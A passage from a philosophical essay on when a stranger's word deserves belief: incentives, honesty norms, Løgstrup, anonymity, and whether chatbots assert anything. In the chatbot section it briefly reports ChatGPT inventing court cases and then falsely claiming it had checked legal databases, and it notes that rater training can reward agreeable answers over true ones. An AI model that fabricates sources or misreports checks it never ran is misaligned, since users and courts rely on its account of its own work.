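Philosophers have used another experiment to explain why people follow norms even when it is against their interests. In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum of money, say €100, and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the responder would accept €1, so the proposer would offer no more than that. Simion and Kelp report that proposers across a wide variety of cultures tend to offer around 40 per cent, and responders tend to refuse much smaller offers.

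Graham cites this to support his view that people follow internalised norms even against their own interests. Simion and Kelp think that here too the norm works by changing the pay-offs, because a responder enjoys punishing a stingy proposer and the proposer has to allow for this.

Simion and Kelp support their explanation with an experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues, who ran the ultimatum game in villages in north-east India for sums of up to 20,000 rupees, about 200 days' pay. The researchers designed the game to produce many low offers so they could study how responders reacted. At the lowest stakes, responders refused about as often as in earlier studies. At the highest stakes, only one of 24 responders refused. Simion and Kelp add that proposers offer a smaller share as the sum grows.

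Changed pay-offs could produce this result. If punishing a mean proposer is worth £20 to a responder, she will refuse £1 out of £10 but accept £100 out of £1,000. The second offer is just as unfair, but refusing it would cost her five times what the punishment is worth.

But an internalised norm of limited strength could produce the same result. A person may sincerely want to uphold fairness, but not enough to give up months of wages for it. The high-stakes game refutes only the view that internalised norms outweigh any sum of money, and does not show that people obey norms because they expect rewards or punishments. The effect of stakes also varies. Simion and Kelp mention a study of several societies in which sums worth two weeks' wages changed nothing.

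The private die roll separates the two explanations better. A proposer may make a fair offer because he fears a refusal, but nobody can refuse or punish an individual die report. Participants still gave up most of the money they could have gained by lying. Their wish to look honest fits Simion and Kelp's emphasis on approval, but that wish cannot easily explain private honesty unless people also care about approval they have not earned. Internalised norms therefore seem necessary to explain honesty toward strangers when the stakes are small. When the stakes are high, the evidence supports Simion and Kelp's warning to Graham that people may abandon a norm if they lose too much by following it.

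The ultimatum game is only indirect evidence about testimony because it concerns money rather than statements. A responder who refuses an unfair offer gives up money to enforce a norm, whereas an honest speaker gives something up to obey one. Faulkner's testimony game centres on the speaker's choice and so is closer to the traveller's situation, but he uses it to make an argument, not to report how people behave.

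### When a motive to lie defeats a stranger's word

A stranger's word can be reliable even if people often lie when they would profit from it, because most strangers have nothing to gain by lying. Suppose that four of every 100 people the traveller might ask would profit by misleading her, and that half of those four would do it, roughly the rate in Gneezy's game when the sender stood to gain $10. If the others are honest, two of the 100 will lie to her. At a taxi rank where 60 of every 100 people would profit, 30 will lie at the same rate. The norm of honesty is equally strong in both places, but a stranger's word is much more reliable where fewer people are tempted to lie.

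These figures also explain why learning about a motive can defeat a belief that was justified a moment earlier. When the traveller discovers that the man she asked has a brother who drives a taxi, the chance that he is lying rises from 2 per cent to about 50 per cent. She has learned that he belongs to the small group in which people often break the norm, but nothing new about his character.

Gneezy's results suggest that a listener should weigh what the speaker would gain by lying against the harm the lie would do. When the sender's gain stayed at $1, raising the receiver's loss from $1 to $10 halved the share of senders who lied. A passer-by who would earn a few pounds by misdirecting someone might lie if he thought she was only out for a walk, but tell the truth if he could see that she was about to miss the last train.

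People may lie more or less often outside the laboratory than they do in experiments. Real speakers usually face the person they would deceive, can stay silent instead of lying, and have not heard an experimenter present dishonesty as an option, all of which should make them more honest. But people who lie for a living have practice and choose whom to approach, unlike the students in the experiments. The experiments are better evidence that incentives affect honesty than of how often a particular kind of speaker lies.

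A hearer who knows that a speaker has a motive to lie can sometimes still learn from him by asking a different question. Wolitzky describes an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a salesman has two products and earns the same amount whichever one he sells. The buyer has no reason to believe him if he says both are excellent, since he would say so even if it were false, but she can believe him about which is better because he has no reason to favour either. Telling her which is better raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds and also leaves her better off.

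A buyer can't rely on a car salesman's recommendation if the salesman earns even slightly more on one of the cars and has no objection to lying, because he will recommend that one. In an experiment on expert advice, Chung and Harbaugh found that most subjects had a limited aversion to lying. They also found that telling the person being advised about the expert's incentives can improve communication but does not guarantee unbiased advice. A buyer who sees the salesman's commission rates can at least tell whether he has a reason to say "this one is better" regardless of the truth.

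## What the normal circumstances of trust are

The Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup thought that people normally take a stranger's word. In *The Ethical Demand* (1956), he gives the example of talking with a stranger on a train. We assume that what the stranger says is true, and we become suspicious only if the stories get wildly exaggerated. Løgstrup allowed that people distrust strangers in advance if informers are at work, the country is at war or the law has collapsed. He had seen such conditions during the German occupation of Denmark.

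Most people would probably agree with him, but a lot depends on what "normal" means. If normal circumstances are just those in which strangers deserve to be believed, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help the traveller. She needs a description of normal circumstances that she can compare with the street she is standing in.

### Four ways in which trust could be basic

Løgstrup also wrote that "trust is basic", and that distrust is the absence of trust. Stern (2017), in *'Trust is Basic'*, sets out four things this could mean.

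On the psychological reading, people start life trusting others and learn distrust later. The critic Henrik Stangerup objected that people normally meet each other with distrust and come to trust each other later, through love or friendship. Løgstrup answered that he was ranking the two attitudes and did not mean that trust comes first in time. Stern also doubts that very young children trust anyone. When a small child on her first long car journey asks "Are we nearly there yet?", it may not occur to her that her father could say anything untrue, so she neither trusts nor distrusts him. Even if people do start life trusting others, that would not show that their trust is justified, which is also the weakness of Reid's appeal to children.

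The transcendental reading is an account of what makes it possible for people to talk to each other. Løgstrup's answer was openness. During the occupation, a Nazi officer questioned Løgstrup's wife to find out where her husband was. Løgstrup used the episode to show how hard it is to stay guarded in conversation, even with someone who will use every word to destroy another person. Liars need openness too, since a lie works only if the hearer takes it for honest speech. On this reading, nobody could learn a language, or learn anything from other people's reports, unless speakers were mostly honest, so a hearer who trusts by default will be right more often than one who distrusts by default.

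On the third reading, trust is better than distrust in the way that health is better than illness. People have to explain their distrust but seldom their trust, just as we might ask a smoker why he risks his health but would not usually ask a jogger why she wants to be healthy. Løgstrup thought that distrust harms both parties because it replaces a person with a fixed picture of them. Stern illustrates this with the bishop in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who gives the ex-convict Jean Valjean a bed within reach of the household silver.

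On the ontological reading, people did not create trust the way they created marriage or the rule of driving on the left. Trust is part of human life, which could not function without it but could do perfectly well without distrust. Stern thinks the third and fourth readings together come closest to Løgstrup's view.

Only the transcendental reading could justify the traveller in believing what the passer-by says, because only it gives her a reason to expect the truth. The bishop's trust in Valjean may have been admirable, but its value was no evidence that Valjean wouldn't steal the silver, and he did. Løgstrup would not have treated that value as evidence either, since he held that anyone who trusts for the sake of some further benefit is no longer trusting. The ontological reading explains why trust is so widespread, but it gives the traveller a reason to believe the answer only if human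 life also requires speakers to be reliable, which is the transcendental claim.

That claim has the same gap as Coady's argument about the Martians. People can be honest enough to keep a language going and still lie to visitors about taxis. Stern adds that the claim supports only predictive trust. The traveller would be relying on a general fact about speech, and her dependence on this man would be irrelevant. Løgstrup was interested in affective trust, so the only reading that could justify her belief is not a good account of what he meant.

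### A society that checks everything

In his Gifford Lecture *Belief and Evidence (II)*, the British philosopher H. H. Price imagined a society in which nobody accepts what another person says until completely satisfied that the person is sincere, observes well and has a good memory. He thought it would hardly be a society at all, and compared it to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live alone and in fear.

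This shows that people need to believe one another, but not that what they believe is true. Price considered the principle that what people say is usually true, and concluded that nobody has checked enough reports to justify believing it. He proposed treating it instead as a policy of accepting what people say until there is some reason to doubt it.

A policy is neither true nor false, so nobody needs evidence for it, but people do need a reason to adopt it. Price's reason is that first-hand experience is scarce. A man in Oxford cannot see what is happening in Newcastle at the same moment, and nobody alive can remember the Norman Conquest. People can make up for this by exchanging information, and they lose very little by doing so, because someone who gives away a fact still has it.

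Price says the aim is to gain as many true beliefs as possible, about the widest possible range of subjects. This makes the policy too easy to defend. If only one statement in three were true, a hearer who believed 900 of them would gain 300 true beliefs and 600 false ones. She would have more true beliefs than someone who believed nobody, but few people would say she was justified in believing any particular statement. The policy is reasonable only where speakers are fairly reliable, and Price names some requirements for this. There must be at least a little honesty, and most speakers must be sane enough to tell perceptions from hallucinations and have memories that are not very defective. It also helps if they report what they saw without adding their own theories.

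### Three meanings of "normal"

Other philosophers of testimony also rely on the word "normal", though they do not all mean the same thing by it. Burge says that a hearer acquires knowledge if she gets her belief "in the normal way" from someone who knows, and both he and Graham tie her entitlement to "normal conditions". Ball, in *Speech Acts*, argues that in normal cases of assertion, speakers know what they assert.

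"Normal" can simply mean "usual". Løgstrup's remark about the train seems to begin as an observation about what is usual, since most passengers do believe each other.

"Normal" can also mean proper. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of the knowledge norm, looks for the rules of assertion in *Knowing and asserting* by treating it like a game. He holds that a speaker who doesn't know what he asserts still makes an assertion, but an improper one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* compares such a speaker to someone who gives an order without the authority to give it. Ball tries to explain how such a rule could arise from ordinary facts about speakers. He starts from normal cases, in which a speaker intends the hearer to believe what he says. A spy's assertion is not normal in this sense if she tells her foreign counterpart something she knows he knows to be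 false, because she wants him to think that her government believes it.

Finally, normal conditions can be those in which a practice or an ability began to work, which is how Graham uses the term. Human eyesight developed in daylight among solid objects, and people learned to understand speech by listening to parents and neighbours who mostly told them the truth.

In peacetime these three meanings largely coincide, but in an occupied country they diverge. Suppose that after three years of occupation, half the strangers who start conversations on trains are informers. Meeting an informer is now usual, but it is still improper for informers to lie, and people learned the habit of chatting on trains when there were none. The meanings diverge in a different way for the mechanic who adds 0.2 to every estimate. His exaggeration is usual, and he and his regular customers developed their way of talking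 with it built in, but it breaks the rule against saying what you do not believe.

Each meaning of "normal" matters to the traveller differently. She can judge how likely a true answer is if she knows what is usual for this subject and this kind of speaker. What is proper determines what she may blame the passer-by for, but it is evidence about the station only if people generally do what is proper. The history of the practice explains why she and the passer-by have their habits, but people can keep a habit after the conditions that made it reliable have gone. It is therefore better to define the normal circumstances of trust as those that make a stranger's answer likely to be true, and then to ask how common they are.

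### Six conditions

The views of testimony discussed so far suggest six such conditions.

1. The speaker and the hearer use words in the same way. Coady, Lewis and Burge build their accounts on this, and every other account assumes it.
2. The speaker is competent on the matter. Fricker includes this in her definition of trustworthiness, and Lackey requires the speaker's testimony to be reliable.
3. There is a norm of honesty and care, and breaking it costs the speaker something. For Graham the cost is often guilt, for Simion and Kelp it is mainly punishment by other people, and for Weiner it is lost credibility.
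4. The speaker has no strong motive to mislead. Faulkner's testimony game and the economists' models of cheap talk show why this matters.
5. Other people can identify the speaker and call him to account. Goldberg (2013), in *Anonymous Assertions*, argues for this directly. Moran's account seems to need it too, since a right to complain is worth little against someone nobody can find.
6. The hearer would notice if one of the other conditions failed. Fricker requires this, and so do some anti-reductionists, including Goldberg.

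None of these philosophers demands all six. Burge, for example, does not mention penalties in his argument from reason, and Simion and Kelp do not require the hearer to monitor the speaker.

Price gives an example in which only the first condition fails. An English traveller in Italy reads "calda" on a tap and takes it to mean "cold". The label is honest and correct, but the traveller forms a false belief because the word means "hot".

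A case from Graham shows why the second condition needs careful wording. A creationist teacher has to teach evolution and studies it until she is nearly an expert. On a field trip she finds a fossil which proves that ancient humans once lived in the area. She doesn't believe this, but she tells her pupils so because the science implies it. Graham argues that the pupils come to know it, since she would not have said it unless the evidence supported it. Some philosophers reply that the children don't really learn anything from a teacher who hides her own opinion. But if Graham is right, what matters is that the speaker's statement depends on the facts. Usually, but not always, it does so because the speaker believes it.

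The motive in the fourth condition need not be selfish. In another of Graham's cases, adapted from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, a man visits his sick mother in hospital and tells her that her grandson is well. The boy has serious health problems but is well today, and his father knows it. If the boy had been ill, or even dead, his father would have said the same thing to spare her. Graham thinks she is justified in believing him but does not know that her grandson is well.

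The third, fourth and fifth conditions can partly make up for each other. A man who gains nothing by lying will usually tell the truth even if nobody could punish him. The passer-by will probably never see the traveller again, but this hardly matters if he has no interest in where she goes. A car dealer has a strong motive to mislead, but he also has a business address and customers who can take him to court. Løgstrup's exceptions fit this pattern. An informer has a hidden purpose in talking to people, the collapse of the law removes many of the penalties for dishonesty, and a war can both give people hidden purposes and remove penalties.

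Informers also show that the fifth condition is incomplete. In an occupied country, people may go to prison for saying what they think under their own names, so they are less honest when they are easy to identify. Others must be able to hold a speaker to account for saying something false, without this making it easy to punish him for telling the truth.

The sixth condition can realistically require the hearer to notice a taxi company's jacket, an implausible answer or a subject on which the speaker is unlikely to be competent. It cannot depend much on watching the speaker's face, since people are barely better than chance at spotting lies that way. Sam, reading the alien's diary, satisfies this condition if he notices that he cannot tell whether the other conditions hold.

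### Anonymous posts

Suppose the traveller looks for directions online before her trip and finds "Station: second left, past the church" in an unsigned post on a travel forum. The passer-by used the same words, but the traveller knows much less about who wrote the post.

Not every speaker whose name we don't know is anonymous in Goldberg's sense. He counts a writer as anonymous to an audience if

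1. nobody in the audience is in a position to find out that he produced the message;
2. he can reasonably expect that nobody in the audience will find out;
3. both are true because his identity is in some way hidden.

A woman who publishes a book under her own name isn't anonymous, even if no reader looks at the cover, but someone who posts under a false name is anonymous even if a skilled hacker could trace him.

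Goldberg lists four things that help a hearer assess a statement: what she knows about the speaker, how he makes the statement, its content and its setting. The traveller can learn something about the first two from a stranger in the street, because she can see and hear him. An anonymous post may leave her with only the content. Goldberg asks his readers to imagine finding a website about a place they know nothing about, where the text is coherent and nothing seems odd, and to consider whether they would notice if somebody had made it all up.

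Readers probably wouldn't notice if a writer were being dishonest, but they might not notice in person either. Goldberg's examples of warning signs include nervousness and avoiding eye contact, which reveal very little about honesty. A reader who can't see the writer's face has therefore lost less than Goldberg supposes.

Goldberg has a better argument, which is about penalties. Readers of the *New York Times* can rely on a journalist they have never heard of because the paper has a reputation to protect, and so takes care over whom it hires and what it prints. An anonymous writer who invents something loses nothing, since nobody will trust him less when he speaks under his own name. Both he and his readers know this, so Goldberg concludes that they have a general reason to doubt anonymous assertions. If a speaker says the same thing to two equally well-informed people, once face to face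 and once anonymously, Goldberg thinks it possible that only the person told face to face is justified in believing it.

Goldberg holds that the norm of assertion is the same for anonymous speakers as for everyone else, and that anonymity only gives hearers a reason to doubt that a speaker has met it. The thesis *Anonymous testimony and epistemic responsibility* argues that we should not apply norms requiring knowledge, truth or belief to anonymous speakers. Goldberg's view seems closer to how people react. If a reader misses her train because an anonymous writer invented a timetable, she will think he should not have posted it, even though she does not know whom to blame.

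Anonymity does not make all statements equally doubtful. Someone who explains anonymously how to reset a boiler has little to gain by getting it wrong, whereas an anonymous review that praises a hotel may come from its owner. Anonymity also lets one person pass for many. Suppose that of 100 people who know the way to the station, two drive taxis and want visitors to think it is four miles away. If the traveller stops one of the 100 at random in the street, she has a 2 per cent chance of hearing the lie. On the forum, each driver might post it 20 times under different names while the other 98 people post the truth once each. Then 40 of the 138 posts, or 29 per cent, are lies, although the people are the same and no less honest than before. (The numbers are invented.)

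Anonymity sometimes makes honesty possible. An employee who knows that a factory is poisoning a river may lose her job if she says so under her own name. Goldberg accepts that fear of retribution is a respectable reason for staying anonymous, and he describes two arrangements that could make anonymous statements worth believing. In the first, which he calls a "security wall", a person or group screens what anonymous speakers say, passes on only what is credible and answers to readers for it. The second is Wikipedia's, where anyone can easily correct an anonymous mistake. This relies on correction instead of accountability, and it needs enough readers who know better, so a false statement about a small town may last longer than one about London.

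In *Anonymity and Testimonial Warrant*, Matheson argues that reductionism requires speakers to give up some of their anonymity and that anti-reductionism does not. The practical difference may be small. If Goldberg is right that anonymity is itself a reason for doubt, an anti-reductionist can treat it as a defeater, and then both sides will want to know more about who wrote an anonymous post.

### Whether the hearer must know that the conditions hold

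The traveller cannot check all six conditions before she believes the passer-by. She does not know whether he has a brother who drives a taxi, or whether anyone in town would mind if he misled her. Price worded his policy with this problem in mind, telling people to believe what they hear unless *they have* reasons for doubting it. He thought "unless *there are* reasons" would make the policy useless, because a speaker may have poor eyesight or a habit of telling people what they want to hear, and the hearer may have no way of finding out.

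In *Trust in the World*, McMullin gives another reason not to demand too much. Discussing Løgstrup, she argues that evidence can never entirely justify our belief in another person's goodwill, because with a guarantee, we would no longer be vulnerable and would have no need to trust. This is a good argument against demanding a guarantee, but not against asking for evidence. The traveller can have excellent evidence that people in this town are honest and still be vulnerable to the man she happens to ask.

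Burge thinks that a person can have warrant without knowing that the conditions hold, and even when they do not hold. Warrant is his general term for what gives a person the right to hold a belief. Graham (2019) examines Burge's reasons in *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?*, using cases about perception. Suppose scientists kidnap a woman without her knowledge and connect her to a virtual-reality machine. Everything looks the same to her, but all her beliefs about her surroundings are now false. On the simplest reliabilist theory, she has lost the right to believe her eyes, because they no longer lead her to the truth. Burge thinks she keeps it, because her eyesight is reliable in its normal environment. Graham agrees, but asks why a method's success in one environment should give someone the right to rely on it in another, where it leads only to error. He thinks that Burge's own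 answer fails, and that a better one has to distinguish two grades of warrant.

The comparison with perception helps only up to a point. The kidnapped woman could not have discovered that her circumstances had changed, and hardly anyone is ever in her position. But people enter abnormal circumstances for testimony whenever they walk into a car showroom, and the setting is usually clearly marked, so a hearer who does not notice is much harder to excuse.

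The case of the grandmother in hospital suggests that knowledge and justification have different requirements. Her son had a strong motive to mislead her, so the fourth condition failed, but she had no reason to suspect it. If Graham is right that she is justified but lacks knowledge, the conditions must hold for a hearer to know what she is told. To be justified in believing it, she needs only to be alert to signs that they have failed and to have found none. A reductionist would say she also needs evidence that the conditions hold. Most adults have some such evidence from years of dealing with other people, although it may concern speakers quite unlike the present one.

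Suppose informers have started riding the trains in an occupied country, spreading false news to see how people react. On one train, a stranger tells a woman who has not heard about them that the bridge ahead is closed. He is honest and the bridge is closed, but she could easily have sat beside an informer. She is justified in believing him, but she probably does not know that the bridge is closed, because it was luck that she met an honest man. That evening a neighbour warns her about the informers. The next passenger she meets may be just as honest, but she now needs to learn something about him before she takes his word.

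## Whether AI systems make assertions that norms can govern

Suppose a traveller who has reason to doubt the people around her asks a chatbot on her phone for directions, and it answers, "Second left, past the church," just as the passer-by did. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing and is then trained by its developers to answer questions. If the chatbot's answer is an assertion, the norms that make human strangers worth believing may apply to it too; otherwise, she needs some other reason to believe it.

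### Whether a chatbot's words mean anything

On several well-known theories, a chatbot's answer has no meaning. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) collects three arguments for this. Some philosophers hold that a word refers to a thing only if the right causal chain connects the speaker's use of the word to that thing, and one version adds that only deliberate repetition extends the chain. Others hold that words get their meaning from what a speaker intends to communicate, and a chatbot seems to have no such intentions. Still others think that speakers must follow conventions. On Lewis's account, people can do that only if they could have done otherwise, whereas a program does what its programming dictates.

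Mallory accepts the conclusion but denies that users are confused. He thinks they are playing make-believe, treating the chatbot as a character who speaks, much as a child treats a doll as a baby. People can learn facts from make-believe. If someone says that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is.

Other philosophers think that the words AI systems produce have their ordinary meanings. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a word's history can determine what it refers to. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a text screen. On their view, his word "station" could still refer to stations because of how other people have used it. The same reasoning would apply to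 a model that learned the word from people's writing.

The traveller can read the answer as English on either view. But a sentence can have meaning without being asserted, as sentences in a novel do. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether a system without a mind has said anything when it outputs "The capital of France is Paris", and treats this as depending on the framework.

### Whether it asserts anything

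Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, people use chatbots because the answers are informative often enough, so informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings and telling stories. Users complain when a chatbot invents a fact but not when it invents a character in a story they asked for, which would make little sense if chatbots never presented anything as fact. Third, a chatbot will often defend its answer when challenged, explain it or take it back, as a human speaker would.

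On the other side, assertion seems to require a speaker who can believe what he says and intends to say it. Ants that happened to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand would assert nothing. Williams and Bayne think chatbots probably meet such requirements partly. They cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. A state that tracks truth and affects the model's output is at least somewhat like a belief.

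Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to toddlers. A small child asked "What did you do today?" may answer "Zoo!" without fully understanding the word or having any idea of her own credibility. They call this proto-assertion, which is to assertion roughly what toddling is to walking.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes another reply. Someone could concede that a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions, call its output "quasi-assertion", and ask why that should matter to the hearer. An airport loudspeaker announcement informs passengers even if a computer makes it. This argument is convincing for airports, where staff keep the flight data accurate, but less so for the passer-by, whose answer is likely to be true because of his beliefs and his dislike of lying. If a chatbot has nothing like these, something else has to make its answers likely to be true.

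### Whether a norm can have any hold on it

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an agent can make assertions only if others can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. As Williams and Bayne set out the argument, this requires that

1. the people it deals with keep track of its credibility;
2. it is sensitive to their doing so;
3. losing credibility is bad for it.

Users keep track of how reliable a chatbot is. Some chatbots may also meet the second condition, because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. Butlin and Viebahn think that current chatbots fail the third, since there is little reason to believe that they are conscious or care about anything. They give the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It meets the first two conditions, but nobody would say that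 it makes assertions or that its users have punished it.

Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer also lacks most other features of a speaker, such as the ability to explain its readings. If it had those features, it would be less obvious that it asserts nothing.

Whoever is right about assertion, the traveller depends mainly on the second condition. A penalty helps her only by making speakers more accurate. People usually have to care about a penalty before it changes what they say, but the thermometer can be made more accurate just by adjusting it. People can likewise check a chatbot's answers against a standard and adjust the system when the answers fall short. This requires much less of the chatbot than Graham's internalised norm would, but it could produce true answers just as well.

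Whether it does depends on what raters reward. Reynolds points out that if raters prefer confident and agreeable answers, training will produce those whether or not they are true. Similarly, strangers in a town that punished rudeness but never error would often give polite but wrong directions. Developers can also train a model against a check that doesn't depend on approval, such as running its code to see whether it works. Reynolds thinks this training does more to make answers correct, but only on the subjects the check covers.

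### Who answers for the answer

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, objects that nobody stakes a reputation on a chatbot's words. A human speaker risks his credibility, as on Weiner's account, and others can ask where he got his information. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, for example, it is useful to learn that both relied on Eve. The essay, which describes the models of 2025, argues that machine text passes on a rough consensus without its sources.

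The essay is persuasive in its main complaint, which is about people who publish a chatbot's text as though they had written it. If they never checked the text, readers are relying on care that nobody took. A human author can fix this by checking the text and vouching for it. Reynolds, for example, discloses that several AI models helped to draft and edit the 2026 paper and accepts responsibility for every claim in it.

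The objection has less force when someone asks a chatbot directly, because they can question it for as long as they like. How much this helps depends on whether its further answers draw on new information. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, describes two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked in legal databases, which it could not access. If a chatbot can search such a database, the same question might expose the error.

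A company that sells a chatbot also has a reputation at stake. It wants people to go on relying on the chatbot, and they may stop if it misleads them, so Weiner's kind of penalty fits the company fairly well. This suggests that the company speaks through its chatbot. Williams and Bayne trace the idea to Philip Nickel, who compared talking machines to an eight-year-old girl whose father has sent her to buy a bag of flour. Although she does the talking, her father makes the request and is responsible for it.

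Williams and Bayne reply that the father decided what his daughter would ask for, while nobody at the company decided to tell the traveller "second left". They add an argument from Butlin and Viebahn. Some proxies only read out another person's words, and a chatbot does more than that. Others use their own judgement about what the person they represent would want to say, but these proxies make assertions themselves, so comparing chatbots to them raises the original doubts about whether chatbots can make assertions.

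The company shapes some of a chatbot's answers much more than others. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the stock reply in which models deny being conscious to the small set of example dialogues used in later training, where it was common. It was almost completely missing from the vast body of text the models first learned from. The people who chose those dialogues therefore largely determined what the chatbot would say about itself, but not what directions it would give to a particular station. An organisation can also adopt a machine's output in advance, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department that stands behind the traffic fines its AI system issues.

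Assurance theories require someone to take responsibility for a chatbot's answer. If a railway company promised to pay for a taxi whenever its chatbot misdirected a passenger, the passenger would have somebody to complain to. A company that prints "Answers may be wrong, so check them" under every reply disclaims responsibility, like a passer-by who tells her not to take his word for it. Without a promise like the railway company's, it is hard to say who is responsible. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, calls this a problem of "many hands", because programmers, managers and others may all have contributed to a false answer. He quotes Goldberg's remark that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, but never the computer.

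### Burge's argument and inherited testimony

Burge argues from an intelligible statement to a rational source, and from there to truth. No step requires anybody to accept responsibility. The traveller finds "Second left, past the church" intelligible, so by this argument she seems entitled to believe it.

Intelligible marks can occur without a rational source. Mallory borrows Kendall Walton's example of a rock whose cracks happen to spell out the story of the three bears. Burge could call this a rare accident and say that anyone who finds the rock may presume somebody carved it until she learns otherwise. A chatbot is harder to dismiss, because it routinely produces intelligible text and can do so because it learned from people who wrote intelligibly. One can therefore trace its words back to rational sources, but none of those people need have presented the chatbot's particular statement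 as true.

Suppose a thousand honest people have written directions to a thousand stations, but nobody has written directions to the station in a particular town. A model that has learned how directions usually go could produce "Second left, past the church" for that town and be wrong, even though all thousand people told the truth. Their honesty is a reason to trust the directions they wrote, but not a new sentence that the model assembles from their usual wording.

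Burge might instead count the model itself as the rational source, if it can draw conclusions and correct its mistakes. The argument would then have the same gap as in the case of the taxi driver's brother, who reasons well but still says what suits him. The traveller also knows she is dealing with a machine, and under Burge's own rule, stronger opposing reasons override a presumption.

Reynolds better describes what a model inherits from the people who wrote its training text as "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". A model can often give right answers because that text contains the results of people looking, measuring and correcting one another. But this does not make the model a speaker who takes responsibility for what it outputs, and its user is not in the position of someone who trusts another person under shared norms.

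The inheritance is worth having only if the original writers were correcting one another towards the truth. Propagandists also revise their work, but to please an audience or a party, and a model trained on propaganda inherits those revisions. The inheritance also stops growing when training ends. If the station moved last week, a passer-by may have noticed, but a model with no information newer than its training text could not reflect the change. Reynolds calls the lasting effect of past corrections "derivative answerability". "Live answerability" requires a way for a new fact to change the present answer, such as an up-to-date map that the system consults.

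A laboratory and a text-only model can produce the same sentence with very different support. The laboratory may report that a sample contains 3.2 milligrams of lead because a calibrated instrument measured it, while the model may produce that sentence because numbers like that are common in laboratory reports. Reynolds predicts that such models will do best on subjects covered by dense, stable writing, and worst on recent events, local observations, exact quotations and lists of authors. Directions in a small town seem closer to the second group.

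### How to judge a source of this kind

A traveller who has only the chatbot's answer might judge it the way she judges other things she reads online. Magnus examines five methods of doing this and argues that chatbots frustrate each one.

| Way of judging | Why it works for familiar sources | Why Magnus thinks it fails for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A respected source has earned its standing | A chatbot produces text with no concern for truth |
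| Style | People who write like physicists usually know some physics | A chatbot can write like an expert about anything |
| Plausibility | A plausible statement from a sincere person deserves some belief | A chatbot does not separate guesses from reports |
| Calibration | A source that is right where you can check is probably right nearby | Good answers on one topic are poor evidence about the next |
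| Sampling | Several sources agree | Asking several chatbots is little better than asking one |

A reader can still reject an obviously absurd answer, but can't rely on an answer just because it is plausible. Magnus illustrates the trouble with calibration using an example from philosophy of science. ChatGPT could explain inductive risk, a much-discussed idea, fairly well, but gave terrible answers about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which is closely related but obscure. It once credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although neither Popper nor Lewis appears in its name.

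Chatbots may share their mistakes, which is a problem for sampling. If three passers-by each have a one in ten chance of being wrong, independently, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If three chatbots learned the route from the same web page, the chance that all three are wrong may still be one in ten.

Magnus took his philosophical example from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and part of his argument is less convincing now. He holds that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world, which is hard to reconcile with Marks and Tegmark's results. A chatbot that consults a map or a library catalogue also draws on more than discourse. His point about style remains more convincing. Among people, fluency in a subject tends to come with some knowledge of it, because both take time to acquire. A chatbot's prose can be equally fluent whether or not it has the facts, so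 readers can no longer treat fluency as a sign of knowledge, as they probably have all their lives.

Freiman concludes that chatbots are a third kind of source. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2023), he argues that theories of instruments deal with signs, such as the position of a needle on a fuel gauge, and so explain little about sentences. Theories of testimony do cover sentences, but they assume a human speaker who has intentions, answers to norms and can betray a hearer's trust. He proposed the term "technology-based beliefs" for what people learn from chatbots, and in his 2024 paper he defined "AI-testimony" as, roughly, a statement that an AI system generates, that an algorithm delivers without another person's direct involvement, and that the user experiences much as she would a human being's testimony. A chatbot's directions fit this definition, but a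 recorded station announcement and a text message from your brother that your phone reads aloud do not.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that a new name does not help anyone decide when to believe a chatbot. The definition of AI-testimony may also leave out important cases. Bell imagines a student who generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands one in as her own work. Her professor realises a chatbot wrote it, but still learns something from it about Soviet media. Because the student chose the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony.

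Bell instead models the chatbot as a testifier without claiming that it is one. A conclusion about human speakers applies to the machine only if the features that support it have counterparts in the machine and no known difference undermines it. Amber Ross reasons this way about AI systems whose workings nobody can explain. Laypeople are sometimes right to defer to experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, so perhaps they may defer to an opaque machine under similar conditions. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes a similar approach, requiring competence and responsiveness to users' needs without attributing beliefs or intentions to the model.

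Bell's test helps reductionists more than their opponents. Reductionists want evidence such as a speaker's track record and biases, and Bell finds counterparts for both in AI systems. Simion and Kelp say the traveller may believe a stranger because the stranger would usually face consequences for lying. But Bell says machines have no counterpart to some human features, including sincerity and vulnerability to the consequences of one's decisions. So the fact that the traveller may believe a passer-by without evidence doesn't show that she may believe a chatbot without it.

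### How much turns on the word

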